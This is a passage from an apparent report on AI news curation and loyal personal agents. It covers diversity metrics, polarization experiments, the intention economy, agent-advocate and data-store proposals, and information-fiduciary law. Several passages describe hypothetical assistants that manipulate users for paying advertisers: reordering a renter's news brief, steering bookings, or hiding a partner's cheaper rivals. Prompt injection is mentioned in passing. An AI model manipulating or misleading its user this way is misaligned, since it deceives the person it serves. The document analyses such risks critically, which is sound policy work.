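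*RADio* (Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues, 2022) compared random selection with four trained recommenders on data from Microsoft News. Random selection differed most from what users had read before. But it scored 0.29 on a measure of how well a ranking matches users' clicks, where 1 is perfect, while the trained recommenders scored about 0.41. Clicks are a rough guide to value, since people sometimes regret what they opened.

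A language model can search for new interests more systematically. *Enhancing Serendipity Recommendation System by Constructing Dynamic User Knowledge Graphs* (2025) describes a live test on the shopping app Dewu, in which a model used each person's searches over 30 days to suggest up to 16 interests they might have. About 27 percent of the items found this way were novel to the user, compared with 14 percent in the control group. The app's other recommendations also became slightly more novel, because the systems behind them learned from how people responded. However, overall diversity rose by only about 0.2 percent, and users don't necessarily welcome novel items.

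### Four theories of democracy

How a brief should vary depends on what news is for. Helberger (2019), in *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders*, argues that there is "no gold standard" because theories of democracy expect different things of citizens. Take an invented dispute over housing, in which six of every ten published stories give the landlords' view, three give the tenants' and one gives that of homeless people. An assistant that picks ten stories about it could follow any of four theories:

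| Theory | What citizens need from the news | Landlords, tenants, homeless people |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | What they choose to read, and enough to vote | Any mix the user wants, or no stories at all |
| Participatory | A fair picture of the main interests in society | 6, 3, 1 |
| Deliberative | Arguments that challenge their own | 3 or 4 each |
| Critical | Voices that others overlook | 1, 2, 7 |

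The numbers in the last three rows follow a longer version of *RADio* by Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2024), which translates the theories into proportional, equal and inverse shares.

On the liberal view, a narrow brief may be good. Helberger suggests that a filter bubble can become an "expertise bubble" in which a specialist learns more about one subject, and democracies rely on specialists. But the liberal theory also requires that people hear about crises and that nobody deliberately excludes an opinion.

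A participatory recommender might nudge someone who reads mostly celebrity news to try some political news. A deliberative one needs personalization, because it can't challenge a person's opinions without information about what they are. Helberger also gives serendipity its largest role in the deliberative model, since chance encounters may make people more open-minded. Critical recommenders favor provocative and emotional material, and Helberger doubts that they would develop under normal market conditions. *Algorithmic News Diversity and Democratic Theory* objects that this debate neglects agonism, a family of theories that treats conflict as a lasting part of democratic life.

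These theories can conflict. Replacing two landlord stories with two about homeless people would bring the proportional brief closer to the critical ideal but further from the participatory one. A provider's promise of "more diversity" therefore means little unless the provider specifies which kind.

### How to measure a brief

The simplest diversity measures calculate how much the items in a list differ from each other. RADio instead compares the list with a benchmark that depends on the question. It compares a brief with what the user has read before to find out whether it matches their interests, with another person's brief to find out whether the two people still have news in common, and with the full set of available stories to assess the balance of political viewpoints.

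Suppose 60 percent of the available political stories are about the government and 40 percent are about the opposition. Two assistants each pick three government stories and two opposition stories:

| Position | Weight | Brief A | Brief B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Government | Government |
| 2 | 1/2 | Opposition | Government |
| 3 | 1/3 | Opposition | Government |
| 4 | 1/4 | Government | Opposition |
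| 5 | 1/5 | Government | Opposition |

Brief A and Brief B both match the 60–40 split exactly, so they score the same on a plain count. But readers pay less attention to items further down, so RADio divides each item's weight by its position. The five weights add up to 2.283. The government stories' weights add up to 1.45 in Brief A, or 64 percent of the total, and 1.833 in Brief B, or 80 percent.

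The next step measures how far each weighted split, Q, is from the benchmark, P. RADio does this with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares both with their midpoint, M = (P + Q) ÷ 2:

JS(P, Q) = ½ × Σ P(x) × log₂[P(x) ÷ M(x)] + ½ × Σ Q(x) × log₂[Q(x) ÷ M(x)]

Here x is each category in turn, government and opposition. The final score is the square root of the formula's result, and runs from 0 for identical splits to 1 for splits with nothing in common. For Brief B, the midpoint is about 70–30, the formula gives 0.036, and the score is 0.19. Brief A scores 0.03.

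Whether a low score is good depends on the theory. Someone who wants proportional coverage would prefer Brief A, while a critical designer might want a high score. The score also doesn't show which side a brief favors, because a brief that leaned toward the opposition could also score 0.19.

Vrijenhoek and colleagues also point out that the formula treats two left-wing parties as no more alike than a far-left and a far-right one. They add that their software used crude labels, such as counting a person as a "minority voice" if it couldn't match the name to a Wikipedia page.

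Counting stories can't detect the differences between AI-rewritten versions of the same article. Yu and colleagues measured these differences between the versions Gemini wrote for specialists and for language learners. On average, about a third of the essential facts found in either version appeared in only one of them.

### Experiments on wider exposure

Showing people opposing views can backfire. In late 2017, Bail, Argyle and colleagues offered American Twitter users $11 to follow an automated account for a month (*Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, 2018). Each day the account retweeted 24 messages from politicians, commentators and organizations on the other side. Republicans assigned to the liberal account became more conservative by 0.12 points on a seven-point scale. Democrats became slightly more liberal, but the change could have been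 due to chance.

Bail and colleagues also estimate a shift of 0.60 points among Republicans who answered every question about the tweets correctly. Only 53 people did so, and the method attributes the whole group's shift to them, so 0.12 is the safer figure. The researchers couldn't establish what caused the backfire. The accounts mostly passed on messages from political elites, who are more polarized than ordinary voters, and seeing more politics may itself have had an effect.

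*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes other experiments that found small benefits or none. One measure of hostility between parties is the "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party from 0 to 100 degrees. When Ro'ee Levy asked people to subscribe to news outlets from the other side, the gap between their ratings of the two parties shrank by about one degree. When Facebook showed people less from like-minded sources, their political attitudes didn't measurably change.

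The tone of what people see may matter more than which side it comes from. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) reports an experiment with 1,256 people on X in the summer of 2024. A language model scored political posts for eight features, including partisan animosity and support for political violence, and flagged posts with at least four. For some participants, a browser extension moved flagged posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91 percent. After a week, these people felt 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party than a control group did. Another group saw more flagged posts and felt 2.5 degrees colder. The experiment didn't try to broaden the range of views people saw.

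Stray and colleagues ran a longer trial, changing what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, X and Reddit over six months around the 2024 US election. Their five alternative algorithms together narrowed the gap between people's ratings of the two parties by about 1.5 degrees, partly because people felt less warmly toward their own party. The changes worked only on desktop computers, so a platform might achieve a larger effect.

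The algorithm closest to exposure diversity added news from 95 credible outlets with varied politics, matched to each user's topics, until that news made up as much as 15 percent of the feed. It reduced polarization by 0.044 standard deviations, a very small but statistically clear effect. But it didn't improve users' knowledge of the news, its main purpose, and users reported worse experiences on the platforms. Another algorithm showed posts in which people broke party stereotypes, such as liberals taking a conservative position. It had no clear effect on polarization and also made users' experience worse. Stray and colleagues suspect that both algorithms replaced posts that users valued.

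Tests with AI assistants are rarer and mostly indirect. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) compared a chat assistant with ordinary search for live events and found that the assistant led people to explore fewer of the three categories on offer (music, sports, and arts and theater). People ask for what they think a catalog contains, and the answers reflect those assumptions. A morning brief doesn't require a question, so it could avoid this problem, but only if it draws on more than existing information about the user.

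A more encouraging experiment, *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), had Americans discuss a political issue with chatbots that took on a party and a position. As the title indicates, chatbots that defied expectations of their party reduced polarization. However, the experiment tested conversations with AI partisans rather than exposure to a wider selection of news.

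Better evidence may come from POPROX, a research service that has sent subscribers personalized newsletters of Associated Press stories since January 2025, according to *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025). *Towards Multi-Aspect Diversification of News Recommendations Using Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) proposes a randomized trial on POPROX that would compare the standard newsletter with more diverse ones and ask readers about enjoyment and news fatigue.

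### Design choices for a curator

The easiest approach to specify is reserving a fixed share of the brief for exploration. A manager at a German broadcaster suggested to Yu and colleagues that one in five recommendations should be a "wildcard" from outside the user's echo chamber. In a 400-word brief with 25 entries, that is five entries and about 80 words, so a dull selection wastes little time. Exploration also lets people rate kinds of stories that the assistant would otherwise leave out. Fixing the share in advance matters because unfamiliar stories will probably get fewer clicks at first, and a system that learns from clicks would gradually remove them.

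Opposing views need more careful selection. The accounts in Bail's study passed on whatever the other side's elites were posting, whereas an assistant could look for the most careful version of an argument. If it wrote that version itself, it might produce a case that none of the user's opponents actually make. Quoting and linking to a real person who holds the view avoids this, and may also usefully show that the real argument is weaker than the one a model would have written.

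A common set of stories addresses a different concern, that neighbors will have nothing to talk about. An editor at a public broadcaster told Yu and colleagues about the "campfire" aspect of news, the experience of discussing the same information. Fishwrap's shared front page had a similar purpose in the 1990s. If an assistant rewrites stories for each user, the shared stories would need a common text, or at least a list of facts that every version must keep. Whoever picks these stories also gains some of the power newspaper editors once had.

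User controls can make the other choices easier to accept. *Exploration on Demand* (2025) criticizes most existing methods for giving users neither control nor transparency, and *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) proposes that AI start a conversation to help people find topics they hadn't considered. An assistant could label each wildcard, explain why it is there and let users choose how many they see on each subject. Someone might want opposing views on taxes but not on a war in which a relative is fighting.

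### Is this paternalism?

Critics can object that a curator who adds opposing views is deciding what adults ought to read. Under Helberger's liberal theory, people who prefer cat videos to politics are exercising a freedom others should respect. Hidden changes are even harder to defend. About three-quarters of Piccardi's participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, although the changes altered how people felt about the other party. One half of the experiment made people feel colder toward that party, which shows that a provider could use the same method to increase hostility.

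One reply is that every brief leaves things out, so no selection is neutral even without added diversity. This is true, but following a user's wishes is still different from overriding them. A better reply is that people's clicks don't express everything they want. Someone who opens the football results every morning may also want to understand the war in Sudan, and an assistant that learns only from clicks will miss that. Participatory and deliberative theorists would add that voters' choices affect other people, who have an interest in how well informed voters are. That argument suits a public broadcaster better than an assistant that is supposed to work for one person.

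Diversity that users choose avoids most of the objection. Levy's participants subscribed to the other side's outlets themselves, and the gap between their ratings of the two parties narrowed about two-thirds as much as in Stray's trial, where the software made the changes. But people with the narrowest reading may decline the offer, and some will ask for no opposing views at all. Including a modest share of opposing views by default, clearly labeled and easy to switch off, would reach more of them. The benefits measured so far are only one or two degrees on a 100-degree scale, and users sometimes had a worse experience. That is enough to justify offering diversity, but not adding it secretly or against someone's wishes.

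## From the intention economy to proposals for loyal personal agents

Labels and opt-outs help users only if the company that runs the assistant decides to build them. Since 2006, the technology writer Doc Searls has promoted an alternative called vendor relationship management (VRM), in which customers own the software that deals with companies for them. Several recent proposals for loyal AI agents have much the same aim.

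### Vendor relationship management

Companies use customer relationship management software to record what each customer buys and complains about, and to decide what to offer next. Vendor relationship management (VRM) would give customers matching tools for managing companies. Someone who moved house could change her address with every company in one step. ProjectVRM, the community Searls organizes, also wants people to be the collection point for their own data, including health records and transaction histories.

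The best-known VRM idea reverses advertising. In a 2006 article quoted by the blog Emergic (2006), Searls described an "Intention Economy" in which a buyer announces what they want and sellers compete for the sale. ProjectVRM's *Personal RFP* compares this to the requests for proposals that governments and large companies send to suppliers. Since 2012 Searls has called such an announcement an "intentcast". A buyer might announce that she wants a used piano for under $900, delivered by Friday. Sellers would learn only what they needed to make an offer, and she would give her personal details only to those she already trusted.

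Searls expected this to be normal by 2022. In ProjectVRM's *On Intentcasting* (2024), he acknowledged that many attempts had come and gone. The surviving services he listed, such as Craigslist, TaskRabbit and Thumbtack, let people post what they need, but only within each service. Searls mainly blames a business culture in which companies prefer captive customers and almost nobody invests in customers' independence.

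That is probably only part of the reason. Sellers won't watch for intentcasts until many buyers send them, which buyers won't do unless sellers are watching. Craigslist and Thumbtack got around this by gathering buyers and sellers in one place, which also makes them intermediaries. The education writer Stephen Downes questioned the premise that free customers are worth more than captive ones and asked for proof. AI agents could remove a smaller obstacle by writing buyers' requests and comparing the replies.

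### Privacy terms that customers propose

Searls also chaired the group behind IEEE 7012-2025, a technical standard nicknamed MyTerms. Websites normally write the privacy terms and visitors click to accept them. With MyTerms, the visitor proposes the terms. According to the engineering association IEEE (2026), the person's software points to one or more agreements on a list kept by an independent body. The company's software can accept one or decline, but it can't negotiate. If it accepts, both sides sign electronically and keep matching records for use in any later dispute.

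The most basic agreement covers only the service itself, so the company may not track the person elsewhere or sell their data. The standard also applies to AI agents, so a user could offer these terms to her assistant's provider. A provider that signed would promise not to sell her plans but could still choose her news however it liked. *AI loyalty* (2020) had earlier suggested that assistants negotiate their users' privacy preferences and warn users when a system ignores those preferences.

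IEEE published the standard on January 20, 2026, after about nine years of work, and its supporters launched it in London eight days later, according to Customer Commons, the nonprofit that promotes it. The standard does not specify how the two sides' software should communicate. *MyTerms Contract Negotiation Protocol (MCNP)* (Curtis, 2026) proposed a method, but it was a draft due to expire on November 21. The agreements were also still drafts when Searls wrote ProjectVRM's *Digital Omnibus Article 88b needs to be about contract, not just consent*, and Customer Commons was looking for money to build a working organization.

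The bigger obstacle is that no company has to accept the contract. Searls points out that Do Not Track, a browser setting that asked sites not to follow people, failed because it was only a polite request. A signed contract is stronger because it is evidence of what the company promised, but a company can refuse to sign if people need its site more than it needs any one of them.

### Two meanings of "intention economy"

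In *Beware the Intention Economy* (2024), Yaqub Chaudhary and Jonnie Penn of the University of Cambridge use Searls's phrase to mean nearly the opposite of what he meant. They warn of a market in which AI companies predict and influence people's intentions and sell access to them. Conversable Economist's *Will AI Bring an Intention Economy* (2025) quotes their example of an assistant that remembers a user felt overworked and offers to book a film they had discussed. Advertisers have bid to make the offer, and the model has matched its wording to the user's vocabulary, politics and preference for flattery.

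Suppose a renter tells her assistant that she may move because her neighbors are loud. In Searls's market, the assistant shares nothing yet, because she hasn't decided. If she decides to move, the assistant announces that someone wants a two-bedroom apartment near a certain rail line from March, for at most $1,800 a month. Landlords reply, the assistant compares their offers, and only the landlord she chooses learns her name.

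In the market that Chaudhary and Penn describe, her "may" is the valuable part because she can still be influenced. The provider uses her remarks and what similar people did to estimate that she is likely to move within six months. Rental agents and moving companies bid to reach her. The next time she mentions the noise, the assistant offers to book a viewing with the highest bidder. If it also writes her morning brief, it could put a story about rising rents first and leave out one about new noise rules. She might then move and believe it was her own idea.

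A loyal assistant would also infer things from her remark. It might remind her that her lease lets her leave in March, which is useful whether or not she goes. Such inference becomes a problem when someone else pays for it or for the reply.

Chaudhary and Penn concede that their intention economy is still more aspiration than reality. The early signs they cite, as reported by the University of Cambridge, include OpenAI's 2023 call for data expressing human intention and an Apple framework that lets developers suggest actions a user may take later. These show companies trying to work out what people want, as any useful assistant must, but they don't show anyone selling the results. Conversable Economist also questions whether the idea is fundamentally new, noting that Vance Packard described the manipulation of desires in *The Hidden Persuaders* in 1957. But a 1957 advertisement couldn't adjust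 to a reader's answers, and it didn't come from the reader's own assistant.

A market that starts from buyers' requests could also become one where sellers pay for placement. *The Agentic Economy* (2025) argues that once assistants can deal with millions of businesses, attention becomes less scarce and the algorithm that matches assistants with sellers matters more. If a few strong intermediaries run the matching, the paper argues, some form of paid ranking is very likely. For example, the renter's request could be entirely her own, but the first five apartments she saw could still be there because their landlords had paid for the ranking.

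Searls's *The Original and the Eventual Intention Economy* (ProjectVRM, 2026) argues that people may rent AI models from large companies but must own the agents that represent them and run those agents in their own environments. Searls admits that such agents don't exist yet.

### How loyal agents would work

In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) distinguish a representative, such as a lawyer, who acts for one side, from a go-between, such as a matchmaker, who deals with both. They expect the first successful agents to be "platform agents", go-betweens that serve the companies running them. Such an agent would control what its users read and how it is presented, whereas people today can still get their news from several platforms.

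An "agent advocate" would represent only its user and run on the user's hardware or in an encrypted private cloud. It could combine several social media feeds into one, without the advertising and tracking. It could also read an article behind a paywall, judge whether it was worth the price and, if not, provably forget it, so that the publisher lost nothing.

Kapoor and colleagues think this requires models that no platform can withdraw, so they want governments to fund open models and affordable computing power. Each agent would carry credentials showing what it can do and who is answerable for it. Deals between agents would pass through independent servers called clearinghouses, which would check for fraud, collusion and prompt injection, in which an AI mistakes text placed in something it reads for an instruction from its user. Regulators would have to stop platforms from shutting the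 agents out.

Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), from the University of Science and Technology of China and the phone maker Huawei, propose splitting the work between the user's device and the cloud in *The Next Paradigm Is User-Centric Agent, Not Platform-Centric Service*. The renter's phone would know her calendar, her budget and where her mother lives. It would send the cloud only what the search needed, such as the number of bedrooms, the rail line and the maximum rent. The cloud might return 20 apartments with reasons for each. The phone would then drop those she had no time to view, rank the rest by distance from her mother and ask her before booking anything.

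This keeps her private information on the phone and lets her agent make the final choice. But the agent can choose only among the 20 apartments it receives, much as the Wisconsin editors could choose only among the stories the AP sent them. If an agent chose news this way, whoever runs the cloud search would still do much of the selecting.

The security expert Bruce Schneier starts from the data. Schneier (2025), in *Building Trustworthy AI Agents*, proposes keeping each person's data in a store separate from any AI system, because building models and protecting data take different skills. The store would have to meet six requirements:

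1. It can take in many kinds of data, from emails to other systems' conclusions about the person.
2. Different AI models can use it.
3. It can prove that its data is accurate, for example to a bank considering a loan.
4. The user decides who sees which parts, can withdraw access, and can check who has looked.
5. It resists attackers who try to change the data as well as those who try to read it.
6. People can use it without security training.

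The fifth requirement matters a great deal for an intermediary because someone who added a false preference to the store could change what the assistant selected for months without altering the model.

Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, had already designed a system of personal data stores called Solid, and Schneier has been working on an extension of it at the company Inrupt. Apps request access to a person's store instead of keeping their own copies of the data. ProjectVRM suggests that a Solid store could also hold its owner's MyTerms agreements and block any app that hadn't accepted them. Data stores make it easier to change assistants and to correct an assistant's mistaken information, but they don't make the assistant loyal, since an assistant with accurate data can still favor its provider.

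The most far-reaching proposal is *Guardian Angels* (2025), by the pseudonymous writer Gwern. Gwern describes trying to phone a great-aunt whose voicemail was always full. She had stopped trusting herself to recognize scams, so her daughter screened everything for her. Gwern expects most people to need similar protection from AI-written deception within a few years.

A guardian angel would be a model trained to imitate one person. It would learn from the person's emails, chats and other writing, ask questions chosen to reveal the most about their values, and keep training on the answers. It would screen all the person's messages and supervise other agents, interrupting the person with only a few hard questions a day. Gwern argues that it would be loyal because it would share the person's goals. It might also resist prompt injection, because a model with a fixed identity would read a forceful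 email without treating it as an instruction.

Gwern presents that last point as speculation. People with stable identities fall for phishing, and a faithful copy might inherit their gullibility. It is also unclear which of a person's wishes the copy should follow. A gambler may want better odds at night and want to quit in the morning. Gwern suggests that the agent ask the user when in doubt, but the gambler's reply would depend on the time of day. Imitation can also be harmful when the agent selects news, because a copy would tend to discard whatever its user would, including good arguments against the user's opinions.

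### Who runs the agent and who pays

| Proposal | Who runs the model | Who holds the data | Who pays | What is meant to keep it loyal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent advocates | The user, or a small company using open models | The user, on a device or in a private cloud | Governments, for open models and computing power; the rest is open | No duties to a platform, plus credentials and clearinghouses |
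| Device-and-cloud agent | The user's device, with cloud services for searching | The user's device | Open, but platforms and agents would share revenue | Rules set by the user, and freedom to change providers |
| Separate data stores (Schneier, Solid) | Any company the user chooses | A store the user controls | Open | The user can see and correct the data and withdraw access |
| Guardian angels | A startup, on tamper-proof servers | The same servers, encrypted | The user, by subscription | Training to share the user's values, and founders who keep control |

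The column on payment is the least developed, though how an agent is funded may determine much of the rest. Zhang and colleagues argue that platforms won't open their systems to agents without something in return, so they propose sharing revenue from the resulting sales. If the agent's maker earned more from some platforms than from others, it would have the incentive to steer users that the design is supposed to remove. A subscription avoids this problem most cleanly, but it limits loyal agents to people who can pay.

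### Objections and replies

Gwern advises designing for a cost of more than $1,000 a month at mid-2026 prices, while Meta's Muse is free for most uses. Continual training is one reason for the expense, since learning from a text takes roughly three times as much computing as reading it. Gwern argues that costs fall quickly, citing an estimate that AI became about three times as efficient each year in 2024 and 2025. At that rate, a monthly cost of $1,000 would fall to about $37 in three years. But that estimate is for a fixed level of performance, and an agent has to keep improving to keep up with attackers' improving models. Since the plan is to sell to executives and researchers first, people like the great-aunt would also be among the last to benefit.

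Running a smaller model at home would be cheaper and more private, but the proposals disagree about whether it would be good enough. Zhang and colleagues think compact models can now do the job on a phone with help from the cloud. Kapoor and colleagues expected in 2025 that running a good agent entirely on a device would be infeasible for some time. Gwern puts open models 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones and adds that most people don't want to maintain servers. The answer probably depends on the task, since a year-old model can sort newsletters well but might miss a deception written by a newer model.

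Gwern's compromise is a cloud server whose hardware proves which software it is running, so a user can check the software before sending any data. This would protect against a provider that secretly swapped the program or read the user's mail, but it wouldn't show whether the approved program was itself biased.

Every proposal is open to the objection that whoever makes the agent may become the new gatekeeper. Zhang and colleagues raise it, warning that the maker sets the defaults and influences which services users can find. They propose letting users inspect and override the agent's choices and take its memory to a competitor. Kapoor and colleagues admit that a company could start with loyal agents and later turn them into platform agents. They don't expect clearinghouses to become new platforms, because each would do only one job. That is only partly reassuring, since credit card networks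 also do one main job and few shops can refuse their terms.

Gwern would rely on the company's structure, with founders who keep most of the votes and a legal form that allows goals besides profit. This protects users from impatient investors but not from the founders. Users' ability to leave seems a better safeguard because it doesn't require trusting anyone's character, though it works only if switching is easy and a better agent exists. A legal duty of loyalty could add further protection.

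Skeptics can also note that earlier attempts to loosen platforms' control, including VRM, mostly failed. Kapoor and colleagues reply that agents are different because a company can build them without waiting for platforms to agree. An intentcast is useless until sellers listen for it, but an agent that can read a website as its user would is useful immediately, at least until the site blocks it. This makes loyal agents more plausible for reading and summarizing than for buying and booking, which need the seller's cooperation.

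Even an agent that its user owned outright could leave out something important by mistake. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers are far from knowing how to guarantee an agent's loyalty. Schneier's audit trail would show users who had read their data, but not which messages or articles the agent had dropped. Gwern's design includes a permanent log of everything relevant that passes between the user, the agent and its sources, mainly so that new models can learn from it. That log could also list what the agent discarded.

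## Loyalty as a legal duty: information fiduciaries

A company that offers a loyal assistant can later make it less loyal, so some legal scholars want loyalty to be a duty that courts or regulators can enforce. They borrow the idea from fiduciary law. A fiduciary must act in another person's interest because that person has entrusted them with something valuable, such as money, health or secrets. Doctors, lawyers and trustees (who manage property for someone else) are the usual examples. An information fiduciary is an organization that owes such duties because people depend on it to handle their information.

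### Four duties

| Duty | What it requires | Breach by a professional | Breach involving an assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Acting in the client's interest, without profiting at the client's expense | A trustee sells the trust's house to herself at a discount | The provider has the assistant hide a paying partner's cheaper rivals |
| Care | Competence and diligence | A doctor overlooks an allergy in the patient's chart | The brief gives the wrong date for a court hearing |
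| Confidentiality | Keeping the client's secrets | A lawyer tells a reporter about a client's debts | The provider tells advertisers that the user is ill |
| Obedience | Staying within the client's instructions | A lawyer settles a case the client wanted to fight | The assistant answers mail it had permission only to sort |

An assistant that summarizes every email accurately but always puts a paying partner's offers first meets its duty of care but breaches its duty of loyalty. An assistant with no conflict of interest can still breach its duty of care if it overlooks a court date in an email.

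The three professions also give different weight to what the client wants. A lawyer generally lets the client decide whether to settle. A doctor needs the patient's consent but may refuse to give a harmful treatment. A trustee follows the document that set up the trust, even if the beneficiary would rather have the money now. Anyone who wants an assistant to behave "like a fiduciary" has to choose which of these approaches it should follow.

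### Balkin's argument

The Yale law professor Jack Balkin (2014), in *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age*, proposed extending fiduciary duties to online companies. Balkin developed the argument in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2015), and it runs roughly as follows:

1. People depend on online companies for services they can't easily provide for themselves.
2. The companies learn a great deal about their users, who can't understand or monitor what happens to that information.
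3. The companies encourage people to trust them.
4. Dependence, unequal knowledge and invited trust are the reasons the law imposes special duties on doctors and lawyers.
5. Online companies that stand in the same position should therefore owe special duties too.

This argument relies on an analogy, so it is only as strong as the likeness between a company and a doctor. Balkin allows that Facebook need not owe its users everything a pediatrician owes a patient, and that the duties should match the service and the kind of dependence it creates. Whether a company is an information fiduciary doesn't depend on its size.

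Balkin also wanted privacy rules that would survive a challenge under the U.S. First Amendment, which protects free speech. A lawyer generally has no right to publish a client's secrets, though a stranger who learned them might. If online companies are more like the lawyer, the government can restrict what they do with personal information without violating their right to speak.

The law has no closed list of fiduciaries. The legal scholar Ethan Leib, quoted by TeachPrivacy, calls the concept "open, flexible, and adaptable to new kinds of relationships". But LPE Project's *Privacy Legislation Not Common Law Duties*, an older post on a law and political economy blog, reported that no court had yet recognized an information fiduciary. It argued that Balkin's idea would work better as a model for new legislation than as something for judges to discover in existing law.

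### Why an assistant fits better than a social network

Balkin's main examples were companies such as Facebook and Google, and several objections to his analogy apply mostly to social networks. Khan and Pozen, in *Symposium: A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, point out that doctors and lawyers make expert judgments about individual clients, while Facebook provides access to a communications network. Doctors also need sensitive information to do their work, whereas Facebook could show people their friends' posts without tracking them across the web. It takes that data in exchange for its service.

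A personal AI intermediary is more like the doctor on both counts. It judges every item for one person, and it has to read that person's mail to sort it.

LPE Project's *When All You Have Is a Fiduciary* adds that platforms have many users who want conflicting things, and that fiduciary law offers no way to choose between them. When Facebook decides whether to remove a post, it can't be loyal to both its author and the person who reported it. An assistant has one user, so it is usually clear whom it should serve.

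The premise about dependence also becomes stronger as filtering increases. Someone who left Facebook in 2014 missed their friends' posts but still got their own mail, whereas someone whose assistant runs their inbox may learn about a rent increase only if the assistant mentions it. The privacy scholar Hartzog (2023) told the US Senate that the law scales these duties to people's vulnerability, and that lawmakers should demand more loyalty, care and confidentiality from companies that deploy language models as people become more exposed to them.

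The fiduciary model doesn't fit perfectly, because each assistant has one user but its provider has millions. If a landlord and a tenant both let the same company's assistant negotiate their lease, the company is working for both sides. A law firm would normally have to turn one of them away. This matters less when assistants only select and summarize, but a provider could still face a conflict if one user's business depended on another user reading the mail it sends.

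### Khan and Pozen's objections

Khan and Pozen's best-known objection is that a duty of loyalty to users would seem to conflict with the fiduciary duties that a public company's directors already owe to its shareholders. At Facebook, for example, what is good for users is often bad for profits.

Balkin's *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020) replies that duties to users and duties to shareholders are fully consistent. In *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, the law professor Andrew Tuch explains that Delaware law, which Khan and Pozen's objection concerns, requires directors to pursue profit within the law. A director who deliberately has the company break its legal duties is liable even if doing so makes money. A duty to users would therefore limit what directors could do for shareholders, much as a pollution law does. Tuch adds that asset managers already owe duties to both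 clients and shareholders, and that courts haven't treated this as a problem.

That seems to answer the objection as a matter of law, though a later article, *Corporate Law's Duty of Data Loyalty*, treats it as only partly answered. The company still has an incentive to comply as little as possible. A user can't easily measure what is missing from a morning brief, whereas a factory's pollution can be measured downstream.

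The business model is a more serious problem. Khan and Pozen argue that a company whose only paying customers are advertisers has little reason to put users first. They add that Balkin has ruled out banning the targeted advertising that pays for the service. Balkin replies that fiduciary duties would themselves transform existing business models. Tuch argues that a company's temptation to serve itself is a reason to impose duties on it, since those without that temptation don't need them.

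Tuch's point is a good one, but the duties must be specific enough to catch the behavior they target, and Tuch agrees that the model's supporters need to be more specific. How much the objection matters also depends on the provider. Dots users pay OpenAI for a subscription, whereas Muse is mostly free and its provider, Meta, makes most of its money from advertising. A duty of loyalty could turn Meta's policy of keeping Muse conversations out of its advertising systems into an obligation it couldn't simply drop.

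Khan and Pozen also worry that the idea helps dominant firms avoid scrutiny. Lawmakers who treat Facebook as a careless guardian of data may overlook its market power, which Khan and Pozen see as a main source of the harm. Balkin answers that fiduciary duties are not a substitute for competition law, and that competition law alone might worsen some threats to privacy. He also wants digital companies to let other applications connect to their services and let regulators inspect their algorithms.

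Both sides can be right. A loyal monopolist is better for its users than a disloyal one, but users still can't leave if its idea of loyalty differs from theirs. The real disagreement is over whether passing a loyalty law would make lawmakers more or less likely to deal with market power afterward.

### How far agency law fits

While Balkin starts from the professions, *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) starts from the law of agency, which covers anyone who acts for someone else, such as a broker selling a client's house. It quotes the standard American definition of agency as a fiduciary relationship in which a principal and an agent agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control.

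Agency law raises useful questions about AI. Kolt imagines a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify whether the agent may use any website, when it must report back or ask permission, or whether it may hand part of the work to another agent. A request to "keep me up to date on my town" is just as open, since it doesn't specify whether the assistant may leave out the town council, rely on another company's summaries or stop covering a subject that the user seems to find dull.

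A homeowner can pay a broker a percentage of the sale price so that both want a high price, check the broker's work, and sue if the broker cheats. Kolt argues that these usual remedies (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) might not work for AI agents, which act at great speed and scale and make decisions that people can't interpret. Kolt therefore wants new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents' activity visible and to settle who is liable for it.

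Placing the duty on the provider instead of the software makes incentives and enforcement more practical, since a company responds to fines and can pay damages. Monitoring is still difficult, because an assistant that discards 120 items every morning makes more than 43,000 such decisions a year for one user.

### A duty on developers and deployers

*Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, proposes placing a duty of loyalty on the companies that train the models and those that offer agents to users. An AI agent can't be a fiduciary because the law treats software as a tool of the person using it, and the agent also has no money to pay a judgment. Courts probably wouldn't impose the duty on the companies either, since agency law requires the principal to control the agent directly. The brief therefore uses agency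 law as a template and calls on Congress to create the duty by statute.

One of at least four proposed obligations would require companies to disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent, such as referral fees. For example, a hotel offer in a morning brief might come with a note that the hotel pays the provider for bookings.

Companies would also have to keep their agents from steering users toward the companies' own products or partners in ways that materially undermine the users' interests. For example, an AI travel agent couldn't book a more expensive affiliated hotel without mentioning cheaper ones with better reviews. This duty goes further than disclosure, which Genasci Smith and colleagues consider inadequate on its own because users often can't see the options an agent rejected.

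The data obligation would let companies use what an agent learns only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to other uses. Training models, selling data and advertising would need that consent. Without it, an assistant that reads someone's mail to write a digest couldn't also use the mail to choose which insurance to advertise.

Finally, agents would need the user's explicit approval before certain high-stakes actions, such as some financial transactions. Genasci Smith and colleagues don't want approval for every step, since that would defeat the purpose of having an agent. This obligation does little for users of a morning brief, because they can't approve what it leaves out.

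The proposed duty is deliberately narrow. It would apply only while an agent was using authority delegated by the user, and only within the delegated task. Similarly, a 1974 law on employee pensions makes a company a fiduciary only to the extent that it performs certain functions. The duty would begin in regulated fields such as health care and finance, so an assistant that managed a user's bank account would probably be covered before one that chose their news.

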